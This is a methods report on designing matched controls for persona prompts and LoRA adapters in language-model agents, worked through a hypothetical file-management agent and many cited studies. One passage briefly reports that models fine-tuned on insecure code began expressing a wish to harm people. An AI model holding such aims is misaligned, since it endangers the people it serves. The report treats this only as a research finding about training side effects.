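# Matched controls for persona and adapter effects in language-model agents

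## What changes when an agent is given a persona or an adapter

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps, through tools or in some environment. Researchers often give an agent a persona, meaning a role, character or identity, and report how its behaviour changes. Some write the persona into the prompt. Others train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, on examples of the character. Both methods introduce other changes, such as extra text or extra training, that might account for the new behaviour. A matched control is a condition that shares chosen features with the persona condition but lacks the one the researchers want to make a claim about.

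### Agents and persona prompts

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers give it tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and write code that connects the tools to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and this code together "scaffolding". The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. An episode is one run of a task from start to end. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that an agent can do harm directly, whereas chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output.

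A persona prompt is text in a model's input that gives the model an identity or character. It usually sits in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's request, and it can be very short. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which reran classic psychology experiments on agents, put a one-sentence personality description in front of the system prompt. One version described a highly agreeable character and another a disagreeable one. A third set of runs had no description and served as an untreated baseline, with the same agent and task but no persona text or adapter.

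An untreated agent may already have a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters from its pretraining text, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. They offer this as a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is. If it is roughly right, a persona prompt modifies or replaces the Assistant, and the baseline shows how the Assistant behaves without that prompt.

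### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual method, low-rank adaptation. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W in the model with W + sBA, where B is d × r and A is r × k, and training changes only A and B. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and therefore how much the adapter can store. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 16 hold about 131,000 between them. The constant s scales the change and normally equals α/r, where α is a number the researcher picks. B starts at zero, which makes BA zero, so adding an untrained adapter does not change what the model computes.

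In practice, adapters are tiny compared with the model. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), adapters of rank 4 to 32 had 0.048% to 0.387% as many trainable weights as the 9-billion-weight model they were attached to. The persona adapters in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) have rank 32 and α of 64, which gives a scale of 2, and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Attaching an untrained adapter of this kind therefore controls for nothing, because the result is the same as the untreated baseline.

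### The records auditor

In a hypothetical experiment, a file-management agent can list, read, move, overwrite and delete files on a company's shared drive. Each task is to tidy a folder, which requires at least one destructive command, meaning one that deletes or overwrites data. In the persona condition, the system prompt describes the agent as a cautious records auditor. The untreated baseline omits this text. The outcome is the share of episodes in which the agent asks the user for confirmation before a destructive command.

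Suppose the share is higher with the persona. The researchers would like to write that the auditor identity made the agent more careful. But the auditor prompt changed at least six things about the input:

- It made the input longer, by the number of tokens in the persona text. (Tokens are the word pieces that a model processes.)
- It put text in a particular position and pushed everything after it further back. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the validity of psychological research with language models, treats position as a possible confound, because early and late text may carry different weight, particularly as the context fills up. In a long episode it does fill up.
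- It added a format, say a sentence beginning "You are", where the baseline may have no such sentence.
- It added content words. "Records" and "auditor" may call up text about retention rules and backups, whoever the agent is supposed to be.
- It implied an instruction. "Cautious" comes close to an order to check first, and might work just as well with no job title attached.
- It assigned an identity, which is the only item here that the researchers' sentence is about.

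A persona also implies a setting. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes how a model given one changed detail tends to fill in a whole plausible scene around it. An auditor persona implies an organisation with legal duties and files that somebody will want to see again. An agent with this persona might ask for confirmation because the files now seem valuable, even if its character hasn't changed.

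*Compared to What?* (2026) calls any edit to a prompt, however small, a "compound treatment", because the variable of interest has to be put into words, and the wording also affects the model. Even swapping a single gendered word changes word statistics and grammar as well as gender. The paper takes three possible responses from the causal inference literature: specifying the intervention more tightly, varying the wording and showing that the effect holds across versions, or establishing when an average over versions is meaningful.

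Studies that add a persona and measure several outcomes usually find that several of them change. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran the same tasks with and without a role in eight models, in chat and without tools. With the role, expert depth rose in seven of the eight models. Strict compliance with explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight. Both effects held after adjusting for reply length. Replies also made more unsupported specific claims in most of the models, but that difference did not hold after the same adjustment. One pair of prompts differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist", and the reply to the prompt with the phrase named specialist methods that the other reply left out. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the identity from the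 effect of putting the words "data scientist" beside a request for Python code.

Prompt length should be kept separate from reply length, because the first is part of the intervention and the second is a result. Longer replies seem to be a common result. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), role prompts produced substantially longer answers, often with added caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. A control text matched to the prompt's length controls for prompt length but not for reply length.

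A persona can also change a score for reasons that have little to do with what the score is meant to measure. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini one-sentence prompts that framed it as under the influence of a drug, then asked 100 multiple-choice questions per condition. Accuracy fell from 45% in the sober control to 10% with alcohol. Doudkin attributes the drop largely to replies that broke the required answer template, so it is weak evidence of what the model could have answered. Similarly, if the auditor persona led the file agent to wrap its commands in prose that the scaffolding could not parse, the agent would delete fewer files and look careful on any measure that counted deletions.

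### The same problem in the weights

An adapter can change an agent without changing its prompt, but the confounds then come from the training. If researchers train an adapter on replies in the auditor's character, the adapted agent differs from the baseline in the intended trait, but also in the prompts it trained on, the style, length and vocabulary of the replies, the number of updates, and the size of the resulting weight change.

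*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) trained adapters on multi-turn dialogues and on social-media posts labelled by Myers-Briggs personality type, and compared the tuned models with untuned ones. A difference between the two could come from the personality labels or from training on posts and dialogues of any sort.

Style is especially hard to keep out because ordinary training picks it up readily. The method in *Small Is Enough* (2026) exploits this. It trains an adapter to predict one user's own writing and leaves the input text out of the training objective, so that the adapter does not learn the machine-like prose it is supposed to replace. A persona adapter trained in the usual way will also pick up any regular pattern in its examples. If most of the auditor's training replies end with a question to the user, the adapter can learn to do the same. In the file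 example, that would directly raise the measured outcome, whether or not the agent was more cautious.

Training can give a model a trait that nobody intended, and whether it does depends partly on the prompts, even when the replies stay the same. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. When the experimenters changed the prompts to ask openly for insecure code, training on essentially the same replies no longer had this broad effect.

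An agent with an adapter also differs from the untreated baseline in its amount of training, since the baseline has had no updates. The method in *Fusian* (2026) saves a series of adapters while a model trains on one personality trait and scores the intensity of each with a personality test. A single adapter corresponds to one point in such a series.

The size of an adapter's weight change is hard to infer from its training recipe. With α fixed at 32, the scale s is 4 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 128, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work on how this scaling shrinks the effective update as rank grows. But Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* shows that the expected change at the first training step does not depend on rank, because BA is a sum of r terms and dividing by r only averages them. Runs at different ranks diverge later in training. The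 learning rate also affects the size of the change, and theoretical work cited in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) treats tuning it as equivalent to tuning the scale. Two adapters with the same rank and α can therefore change the weights by quite different amounts, so a researcher has to compute sBA after training and measure its size.

### What the untreated baseline can show

Subtracting the baseline's confirmation rate from the auditor's gives the combined effect of everything that differed between the two conditions. If tasks and episodes are sampled fairly, this is a sound estimate of a real causal effect, and it may be all a company needs to decide whether to ship the auditor prompt. But it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the identity. Running ten times as many episodes would make the estimate of the total more precise without separating the identity's contribution from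 those of the other differences.

Comparing two persona conditions can partly separate the effect of a description's content from the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the agreeable and disagreeable conditions each have one extra sentence in the same place, so the mere presence of a sentence cannot explain a difference between them, though it could explain a difference between either one and the condition with no description.

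### Placebos and active controls

Clinical trials have long had to separate a treatment's effect from other causes of improvement. A patient who receives a drug also swallows a pill, gets attention from staff and expects to improve, and many illnesses get better by themselves. Comparison with a waitlist group, whose members receive the treatment later, accounts for natural recovery, while comparison with a placebo group also accounts for expectation. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) states the rule that a treatment counts as effective only if its effect is larger than the placebo's. Some drug trials use placebos that mimic the drug's side effects so that patients cannot guess which pill they have, as *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* describes.

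Estimated effects can differ greatly between types of control. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.89 standard deviations for group therapy against waitlists and minimal attention. The effect was 0.28 against usual treatment and −0.12 against active controls, with an interval from −0.74 to 0.49 for the latter. Each figure comes from different trials, so the type of control may not explain the whole gap, and the last interval is too wide to show that the therapy adds nothing beyond an active control.

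"Active control" has two meanings. In drug and device regulation, it is another treatment with a known effect. In studies of cognitive training, it is a similar programme without the ingredient under test, and this meaning is the useful one for personas. *Describing what the body plays*, a reporting checklist for body-percussion studies, lists a similar control called the dismantling control, which is the same intervention minus one component. Removing exactly one component is difficult. In *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review with authors from a digital therapeutics company, Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022) discuss an insomnia programme whose control version lacked both the core therapy content and the suggested sleeping hours, so either omission could have produced the difference.

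Which parts of a treatment count as incidental depends on the theory being tested. In a drug trial, a supportive relationship with the clinician counts as part of the placebo, but in psychotherapy it may be one of the main things that work. Similarly, the word "cautious" in the auditor prompt is a nuisance variable if the claim is about professional identity, but part of the treatment if the claim is about a cautious character.

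Like a placebo, a matched control holds incidental features fixed. Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, describe placebo texts as a means of accounting for the effects of an experiment's ancillary features. Other parts of the analogy do not carry over. A researcher can restart the same agent on the same task under every condition, so there is no natural recovery to account for, and the comparison does not require assuming that a model hopes to get better.

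Active controls may have effects of their own, and this warning also applies to text given to agents. Lutz and colleagues note that a control app with the same structure and engaging features as the real one may help patients a little. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), researchers gave financial agents a persona's investment mandate and compared three conditions: the mandate at the start only, the mandate repeated at every step, and boilerplate of matched length and position at every step. The boilerplate contained no behavioural instruction, yet it shifted behaviour slightly compared with the mandate at the start only (p = 0.041). Repeating the mandate had an effect about ten times as large. The test covered one model with five random seeds per persona, so the small shift is weak evidence by itself. The researchers suggest that any text in that position disturbs the agent a little. But the boilerplate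 also said that the simulation was for research and evaluation, and that information may itself have affected the agent's behaviour.

Replacing a persona with somebody else's description causes a different problem. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced the content of a personality profile with mismatched material of almost the same length (513.92 tokens on average, against 514.27). The paper acknowledges that the mismatched material may contradict the rest of the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing the profile.

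For the file agent, this is a reason to keep the untreated baseline when adding a control text. Suppose the control text mentions records and audits but doesn't say that the agent is an auditor, and the confirmation rate is nearly the same as with the persona. Perhaps neither text has an effect, or perhaps the words alone make the agent ask for confirmation more often. We can distinguish these explanations only by comparing the results with runs that have no added text.

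## Choosing the comparison that fits the claim

The controls a study needs depend on what the researchers want to claim. An untreated baseline is enough to test whether adding a prompt makes the agent ask more often, because that claim is about the whole prompt. If the claim is that the agent asks more often because the prompt makes it an auditor, the comparison has to hold the other parts of the prompt fixed.

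In the table, μ(c) is the mean outcome under condition c across tasks and repeated runs. For the file agent, μ(c) is the confirmation rate.

| Claim | Contrast | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| This deployment change alters behaviour | μ(persona) − μ(untreated) | Both conditions use the same model, tools, settings and tasks, and the tasks resemble those in deployment |
| The persona's meaning does it | μ(persona) − μ(vocabulary-matched), reported with μ(vocabulary-matched) − μ(length-matched) | The control texts share the persona's length, position and format; the vocabulary-matched text also shares its content words but assigns no identity |
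| This particular persona does it | μ(persona) − the average of μ(mismatched persona) over several | The mismatched personas are as long and detailed as the real one, and have no bearing on the outcome |
| Training in the trait does it | μ(trait adapter) − μ(control adapter) | Both adapters come from the same recipe, and their training data differ only in the trait |

The deployment claim needs the fewest assumptions. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, write the average treatment effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same subject's outcomes with and without the treatment. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each person in a trial, so they rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. An agent can attempt the same task under both conditions, which removes differences between tasks from the comparison.

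The other claims are about a feature of the text or the training data, which researchers can't assign directly. As *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out, experimenters can usually randomise only whole texts, and each text has other features besides the one they care about. We can credit a difference in outcome between two texts to one feature only if the texts differ in no other way that affects the outcome.

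Texts can also differ in what they leave unstated. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk could shift the colour of phone case the user chose. *The Illusion of Intervention* offers a way to detect such shifts. Its simulated users, specified only by age and sex, received one of two interventions, such as an assistant that either praised or criticised a book. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers then asked about traits like race and citizenship, which no assistant could change in a real person. The answers often differed between the interventions, though the size of the difference varied widely between models.

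Both studies concern simulated users, but the check would also work for the file agent. Researchers could ask the agent, in separate runs, how large the company is and whether backups exist. If the answers differ between the auditor prompt and its control, the two prompts imply different settings as well as different identities.

Comparing an adapter with a control adapter trained on data without the trait rules out the general effects of fine-tuning, as long as removing the trait from the data didn't also change the tasks or the style or length of the replies.

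### Any persona, or this one

Giving a model a persona can have a large effect even when it matters little which persona is used. In one task from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a model had to divide points between two groups. In one version of the task, the model refused in 23.8% of runs with no persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Either persona cut refusals by more than 20 percentage points, while the two personas differed by only 0.6 points. These figures support the claim that a persona reduces refusal, but not the claim that agreeableness does.

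Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found the opposite pattern with profiles that describe the user rather than the agent. They measured how often 14 models agreed with user claims that the models should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile that matched the user directly before the query raised this rate in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Somebody else's profile changed the rate little, so the increase came mostly from the profile's content rather than from the presence of a profile.

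Results can also fall between these extremes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) replaced each persona's biographical facts with facts sampled at random from 14 other personas, and the effect under study shrank but stayed positive. Subtracting the effect of a mismatched persona would have removed the part that personas share, which is appropriate for a claim about one persona but not about personas in general.

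The mismatched persona must also differ from the real one only in the relevant content. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) compared two software-engineer personas with a research-librarian persona of matched length. One engineer's description mentioned that he tends to write short code, which the paper treats as a confound. A difference in code length between that engineer and the librarian could come from this remark rather than from his profession.

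When a claim covers several personas, researchers should compute the contrast for each one before averaging. In *FinPersona-Bench*, repeating the mandate had large effects in opposite directions for different personas, and the pooled comparison with boilerplate was not significant (p = 0.720).

### Splitting a 14-point effect

Suppose the researchers run the invented file agent under four conditions. It asks for confirmation in 20% of episodes with no added text and in 23% with filler of the same length as the persona prompt. The rate is 31% with a text that contains the prompt's cue words ("records", "auditor", "cautious") but gives the agent no role, and 34% with the full persona. We treat these rates as exact for now, although real ones would have confidence intervals.

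The total effect splits into three steps:

34 − 20 = (23 − 20) + (31 − 23) + (34 − 31) = 3 + 8 + 3

Of the 14 points, adding text of this length accounts for 3, the cue words for 8, and assigning the identity for 3. A paper about professional identity can therefore attribute only about a fifth of the total to identity. A study whose only control was the untreated baseline would have attributed all 14 points to it.

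### Crossing identity with vocabulary

The 3 points for identity come from comparing two texts that both contain the cue words. Identity might have a larger or smaller effect without them. To find out, the researchers need a fourth text that assigns the identity but avoids the words, perhaps "You are the person who checks the company's books at year end". *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges a similar gap, since it did not run the control with a bare name and no traits that it would need to learn whether any identity would reduce refusals.

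Suppose the rate with the fourth text is 25%. The four texts now form a two-by-two design. The untreated baseline falls outside this design because it has no text.

| | Without cue words | With cue words | Effect of cue words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 23% | 31% | +8 |
| Auditor identity | 25% | 34% | +9 |
| Effect of identity | +2 | +3 | Interaction: +1 |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor while the other stays fixed. Identity has a simple effect of 25 − 23 = 2 points without the cue words and 34 − 31 = 3 points with them. The interaction is the difference between these, 3 − 2 = 1 point. The simple effects of the cue words, 31 − 23 = 8 points and 34 − 25 = 9 points, also differ by 1 point. Identity and the cue words therefore contribute almost independently here, and the cue words contribute far more.

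The average of the two simple effects, 2.5 points, can serve as a single summary number. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* describes this kind of average, the effect of one feature averaged over the others, as the usual target in conjoint experiments. In these experiments, people judge descriptions whose features vary independently.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested agents in a game with and without personas, and with payoffs hidden or visible. This two-by-two design shows whether agents still act in character when they can see that another move has a higher payoff. The agents without personas still had role labels such as "Industrialist" and "Government", so the persona effect in this study is the effect of adding a description of the role's identity and motives to that label.

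### Why the order of subtraction matters

The earlier split added the cue words first and the identity second, which gave 8 points to the words and 3 to the identity. Adding the identity first gives 2 points to the identity and 9 to the words. Both splits add up to 11, the gap between filler and persona. Changing the order always shifts each factor's share by the size of the interaction, which is only 1 point here, so the order makes little difference.

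Now suppose the text with the identity but no cue words had given 33% instead of 25%. Adding the words first still attributes 8 points to them and 3 to the identity, but adding the identity first attributes 10 points to it and 1 to the words. The interaction is 3 − 10 = −7, because either ingredient alone produces most of the effect and adding the other increases it only slightly. It is better to report all four rates, since neither order is the correct one and averaging them, which gives 6.5 points for the identity and 4.5 for the words, is just a convention for dividing the overlap.

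Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a user profile and a long conversation (32,000 tokens) in the same user's character. The profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, and the two together raised it by 3.53. With the conversation already present, adding the profile raised it by 1.82 points, so the conversation alone must have raised it by about 1.7. But adding the conversation after the profile lowered it by 3.44 points. The same conversation therefore seems to increase or reduce inappropriate agreement depending on whether the profile is already present.

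They suggest two reasons. The conversation pushes the profile further from the query, and it may also repeat what the profile contains. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding adds distance without repeating anything about the user. After that conversation, the profile still added 3.87 points. Distance or length therefore seems to explain some of the fall from 6.97 to 1.82, and repetition could plausibly explain the rest.

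### Whether matching the words removes the treatment

One objection to vocabulary matching is that it understates the persona's effect. A model learns that it is meant to be an auditor only from words such as "auditor" and "records" and its associations with them. A control that contains those words already conveys much of the persona, so subtracting it removes part of the effect being measured. A control that matched every feature of the persona prompt would be identical to it, and the difference would be zero.

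Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) provide some evidence for the premise in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They had agents play three investigation games with the same structure but different stories, and scored how consistently each persona's behaviour carried over between games, as an average correlation. One persona "prefers learning through conversation and discussion". When they rewrote it to keep the collaborative disposition but drop the concrete words, its score fell from 0.22 to 0.01, over 63 sessions per version. A similar rewrite of another persona cut its score from 0.862 to 0.370.

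The experiment did not isolate vocabulary, because the rewrites were also harder to read, with phrases like "intersubjective knowledge construction". The starting score of 0.22 was also weak, since randomly shuffling the persona labels produced scores above 0.33 about 5% of the time. The number of action words in a persona does not by itself explain the persona's effect. Across the ten personas, it did not significantly predict how well behaviour transferred, and a persona with no action words ranked second for consistency.

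Whether the objection succeeds depends on which effect a claim is about. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects that a feature of a text can have on readers. The natural effect includes the other language that usually accompanies the feature. The isolated effect keeps the rest of the text to the same distribution whether the feature is present or absent:

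τ* = E[Y(feature present, rest of text) − Y(feature absent, rest of text)]

If auditor prompts normally contain the cue words and other prompts don't, the natural effect of the auditor identity is 34 − 23 = 11 points. The isolated effect is 2 points if the rest of the text never contains the cue words, 3 if it always does, and in between if it sometimes does. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) similarly distinguishes changing one perceived feature of a text from assigning a label, which may change other features too.

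The objection is correct for a claim about deployment, because a company would ship the identity and the cue words together. The effect is then 14 points. The objection is also correct for the claim that describing the agent as a cautious records auditor makes it ask more often. The cue words are part of that description, so the control should match only length and format, and the effect is 11 points.

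The objection fails when the claim is that having the role matters beyond the mention of auditing and caution. A text that mentions these things without giving the agent the role already produces 31%, so the words are a rival explanation and the role adds 3 points. The objection also fails when the claim is that any description of the same auditor would work. If that were true, the version without cue words would produce close to 34%, but it produces 25%. The results from Wang and colleagues support the objection's premise but count against this broader claim, because a persona that works through particular words may lose its effect when paraphrased.

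A claim about a cautious character falls between these cases, and its control should contain "records" and "auditor" but leave out "cautious".

A control can match only so much of a text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael require overlap, meaning that the rest of the text must not determine whether the feature is present. No control could include every phrase that implies the agent is an auditor and still lack that identity. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same trade-off in statistical adjustment. Controlling for a very detailed representation of a text removes the variation in the treatment, while controlling for a crude one leaves out other features that can bias the estimate.

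The objection is stronger when the matched variable is something the persona causes. The increase in unsupported claims did not hold up after adjustment for reply length, but Ji and colleagues still count it as a drawback of personas because the persona made the replies longer. Adjusting for length tests only whether the persona adds unsupported claims in some other way.

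## Building prompts matched on length, position and format

Adding filler to the invented file agent's prompt raised its confirmation rate from 20% to 23%, and adding the full persona instead raised it to 34%. The 11-point difference measures the effect of the persona's content only if the filler matches the persona text in every other respect. If the filler is shorter, sits in a different place or hints at how to behave, some of the difference may come from the mismatch.

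### Matching the texts step by step

Suppose the auditor persona takes up 60 tokens under a heading in the system prompt. A researcher can build its length-matched control in six steps:

1. Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model that runs the agent. Models split text differently, so two texts with equal numbers of words or characters may differ in tokens, and a match for one model may fail for another. It is safest to count the whole assembled prompt, because the formatting around a message adds tokens too.
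2. Put the filler exactly where the persona was, in a message with the same role. The role is the label that marks a message as coming from the system, the user or the model. Everything after the filler then starts at the same distance from the beginning.
3. Keep the headings, field names and sentence forms. If the persona opens with "You are a cautious records auditor", the filler might open with "You are connected to a shared drive", which is true in both conditions and assigns no role.
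4. Write filler that neither tells the agent what to do nor describes what sort of agent it is.
5. Repeat the filler as often as the persona. If the scaffolding adds the persona to the conversation at each of 40 steps, it adds 2,400 tokens by the end. Filler that appears only once would leave a gap of 2,340.
6. Report the gap that remains.

Let gᵢ be the number of tokens in control text i minus the number in persona text i. The mean of gᵢ can be close to zero even when pairs match poorly, because controls that are too long and too short cancel out. The mean of |gᵢ| avoids this cancellation. In *PsyAgent*, the average lengths of the full prompts and their controls differ by 0.35 tokens, while the mean absolute gap is 2.73 tokens. Both are small for a prompt of about 514 tokens, but only the mean absolute gap measures how closely a typical pair matches.

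Even perfectly matched prompts don't control the length of the agent's replies, so researchers have to account for differences in reply length when they analyze the results.

### Choosing the filler

Four kinds of filler are easy to produce:

| Filler | Example for the file agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | One word, 60 times | Has no sentences, and may look like a fault |
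| Boilerplate | "This service is available on weekdays. Terms may change." | Often contains a warning |
| Neutral facts | "Copper is a metal. The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | Has no obvious reason to be there |
| Generic task advice | "Read the whole request. Work through the folder in order." | Tells the agent how to behave |

Repeated tokens give the most exact length match, since the researcher can add or remove one at a time. But they match the persona only in length and position, so any readable sentence in the persona's place might have produced the same difference. They can also distort the results if the agent stops to ask the user about the strange string and a careless scoring rule counts that question as a confirmation.

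Boilerplate notices look natural in a system prompt, but they usually contain warnings, which could affect the agent's behavior. For example, a line about liability for lost data would be poor filler for an agent that deletes files.

Neutral facts contain the least instruction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' long conversation about mathematics, science and coding is filler of this kind because it repeated nothing about the user. Neutral facts about the agent, such as a birthplace, begin to give it an identity, so they belong with persona controls.

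Generic task advice violates the fourth step. "Check your work", for example, could raise the confirmation rate directly. Such advice shouldn't be used as a length control, but it is still the right comparison for a claim that the persona works better than ordinary instructions.

Boilerplate and neutral facts are therefore the best default fillers, preferably in several versions. If three fillers gave confirmation rates of 22%, 23% and 24%, their wording would matter little compared with an 11-point gap. If they gave 21%, 23% and 32%, the third filler would probably contain something that affects caution, and reporting only the 25% average would hide that.

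### Boilerplate at every step of an episode

The placebo test in *FinPersona-Bench* shows how much a few lines of boilerplate can affect an agent's behavior. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded for 200 simulated days in a market with no clear trend. Three personas and five random seeds gave 15 matched runs per condition. All three conditions kept the persona in the system prompt, so the experiment tests the effect of repeating a persona's mandate rather than of having a persona.

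The score is the average distance between the share of the portfolio held in cash and the persona's target share. Lower is better.

| Persona | Target cash share | Mandate at start only | Boilerplate at every step | Mandate at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |
| Conservative | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |

The boilerplate moved the aggressive, balanced and conservative personas slightly further from their targets, by 0.003, 0.045 and 0.047 respectively. This is the small shift mentioned earlier (p = 0.041). The mandate moved their scores by 0.112, −0.015 and −0.173. The researchers' description of the mandate's effect as an order of magnitude larger than the boilerplate's is true only of the aggressive persona. The mandate's effect on the conservative persona was just under four times the boilerplate's,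 and the balanced persona moved three times as far with the boilerplate as with the mandate. Averaged over personas and ignoring direction, the mandate moved the score by 0.100 and the boilerplate by 0.032.

The researchers conclude that the content of the mandate matters, not just the presence of text in that position. They argue that an effect of position should push every persona the same way, whereas the mandate improved one persona's score and worsened another's. But the score is a distance from a target, and the targets differ, so the same push could improve one score and worsen another. If repeating the mandate made every agent hold more cash, the conservative agent would get closer to its target of 1.0, while the aggressive agent could overshoot its target of 0.2. Something like this may have happened, because the aggressive agent scored 0.300. An agent that holds less cash than a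 target of 0.2 can miss it by at most 0.2, so the aggressive agent must have held more than 40% in cash on at least some days.

The conservative persona gives better evidence for the same conclusion. Its target is 1.0, so we can read its average cash share directly from the score. That share was 9.7% with the mandate at the start only, 5.0% with the boilerplate and 27.0% with the repeated mandate. The boilerplate and the repeated mandate were in the same position but moved the cash share in opposite directions, so position alone can't explain the repeated mandate's effect.

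The fall from 9.7% to 5.0% fits the earlier suggestion that the boilerplate's content affected the agent. The boilerplate includes the sentence "All portfolio values are hypothetical", which gives an agent less reason to protect its money. A second filler that didn't mention the simulation would help settle whether the content had an effect.

The match in length and format was only approximate. The same 23-word notice served as the control for mandates of 27, 30 and 33 words. The openings match well, since both kinds of text start with a label in capitals, "NOTICE" or "REMINDER". But the mandates are written as orders to "you", with key words in capitals, while the notice is written as plain statements. The comparison therefore includes the effect of these differences in wording and capitalization.

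The researchers also checked whether the filler had strengthened the persona. They trained a classifier to recognise each persona from the reasons agents wrote for their trades. It gave the intended persona an average probability of 66.5% with the mandate at the start only, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. The boilerplate therefore didn't make the agents sound more like their personas. This check is easy enough to run on any filler.

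A separate test shows why filler has to recur as often as the persona. For the aggressive persona, the same probability was 49.5% without repetition, about 59% when the mandate appeared every 5, 25 or 100 steps, and 93.5% when it appeared at every step. These figures come from three seeds and describe how the agent wrote, but they suggest that repeating a text at every step can have a quite different effect from repeating it every fifth step.

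### Keeping the headings and changing the content

Structured personas need a different kind of filler, because the control must match their headings too. The prompts in *PsyAgent* describe a person's education, life experience, social background and cultural tastes in fixed fields. *PsyAgent* scores from 0 to 100 how closely a model's answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire match a target profile. This score measures how a model describes itself, not what an agent does.

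| Prompt | Mean tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 514.27 | 72.18 |
| Profile removed | 285.63 | 55.21 |
| Another person's profile in the same fields | 513.92 | 55.73 |

Removing the profile lowered performance by 16.97 points, but it also removed 229 tokens and four headings. The third prompt restored the length and headings with content from a "donor" profile that did not fit the target, and recovered only 0.52 points. This is good evidence that the shorter prompt does not fully explain the drop.

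*PsyAgent* warns about contradictory content, so the result does not show that length and headings add half a point. The result would look the same if length and headings added 5 points and the contradiction took away 4.5. A cleaner filler would keep the four fields and fill them with material that implies nothing about personality, perhaps the year a school opened.

Results from removing the profile's four fields one at a time suggest that matching prompts on structure matters. The losses ranged from 6.41 to 14.31 points and totaled 35.76, more than twice the loss from removing all four together. The profile may work only when it is complete, or a gap in the usual structure may do some harm whatever the missing field contained. The single removals can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers made a length-matched version only for the whole profile.

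### A placebo that is three-quarters shorter

Some studies use the word "placebo" for a condition that leaves the persona out. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), four language models played caregivers who had detailed psychological profiles and had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. The same models also served as judges, reading the transcripts and trying to infer the profiles without access to the specifications.

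For the placebo, the researchers removed the profile, the instruction to act it out, and the word "personality" where it appeared in a list of biographical details. The demographics, scenario and task stayed byte-for-byte identical. These deletions shortened the prompt by 72%, from 6,243 characters to 1,723, so the control changed the prompt's length as well as removing the profile. In this report's terms, it is closer to an untreated baseline than to a length-matched control.

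How much a difference in prompt length matters depends on the outcome. Fonseca and colleagues found that, with GPT-4.1 playing the caregivers, the correlation between the specified profiles and the judges' scores was 0.78 with the profile in the prompt and 0.41 without it. A judge can't identify the anxious caregiver from extra length alone, so length is a weak alternative explanation for this kind of difference. It could still contribute, for instance if longer prompts made the caregivers say more about themselves. Any added text might raise or lower the file agent's confirmation rate, so the same control would leave length as a serious alternative explanation for a change in that rate.

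The researchers point out that they couldn't keep the instruction to enact a profile after removing the profile. But they could have matched the length by keeping the section headings and describing how each questionnaire is laid out, without giving the caregiver's level on it. They would have needed a separate filler for each caregiver because the prompts varied in length. The profiles included sample phrases for high and low levels of a coping style but none for medium levels, so caregivers with more extreme coping styles had longer prompts.

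### When to swap the system and user channels

If the persona and the filler are both in the system prompt, the comparison between them is fair, but it applies only to that channel. A study that compares two kinds of text presented in different channels also needs to swap the channels.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, with information about the user rather than an agent's persona. They gave 13 models a news item and measured how far each model's commentary moved left or right when the prompt included the user's political identity, the user's opinion, or both. The identity went in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message. Models that responded strongly to identity tended to respond weakly to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Llama-3.3-70B's measured gap between rightward and leftward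 shifts was 4.6 for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Kimi-K2.5's gap was 15.8 for identity, and it moved away from the user's stated opinion.

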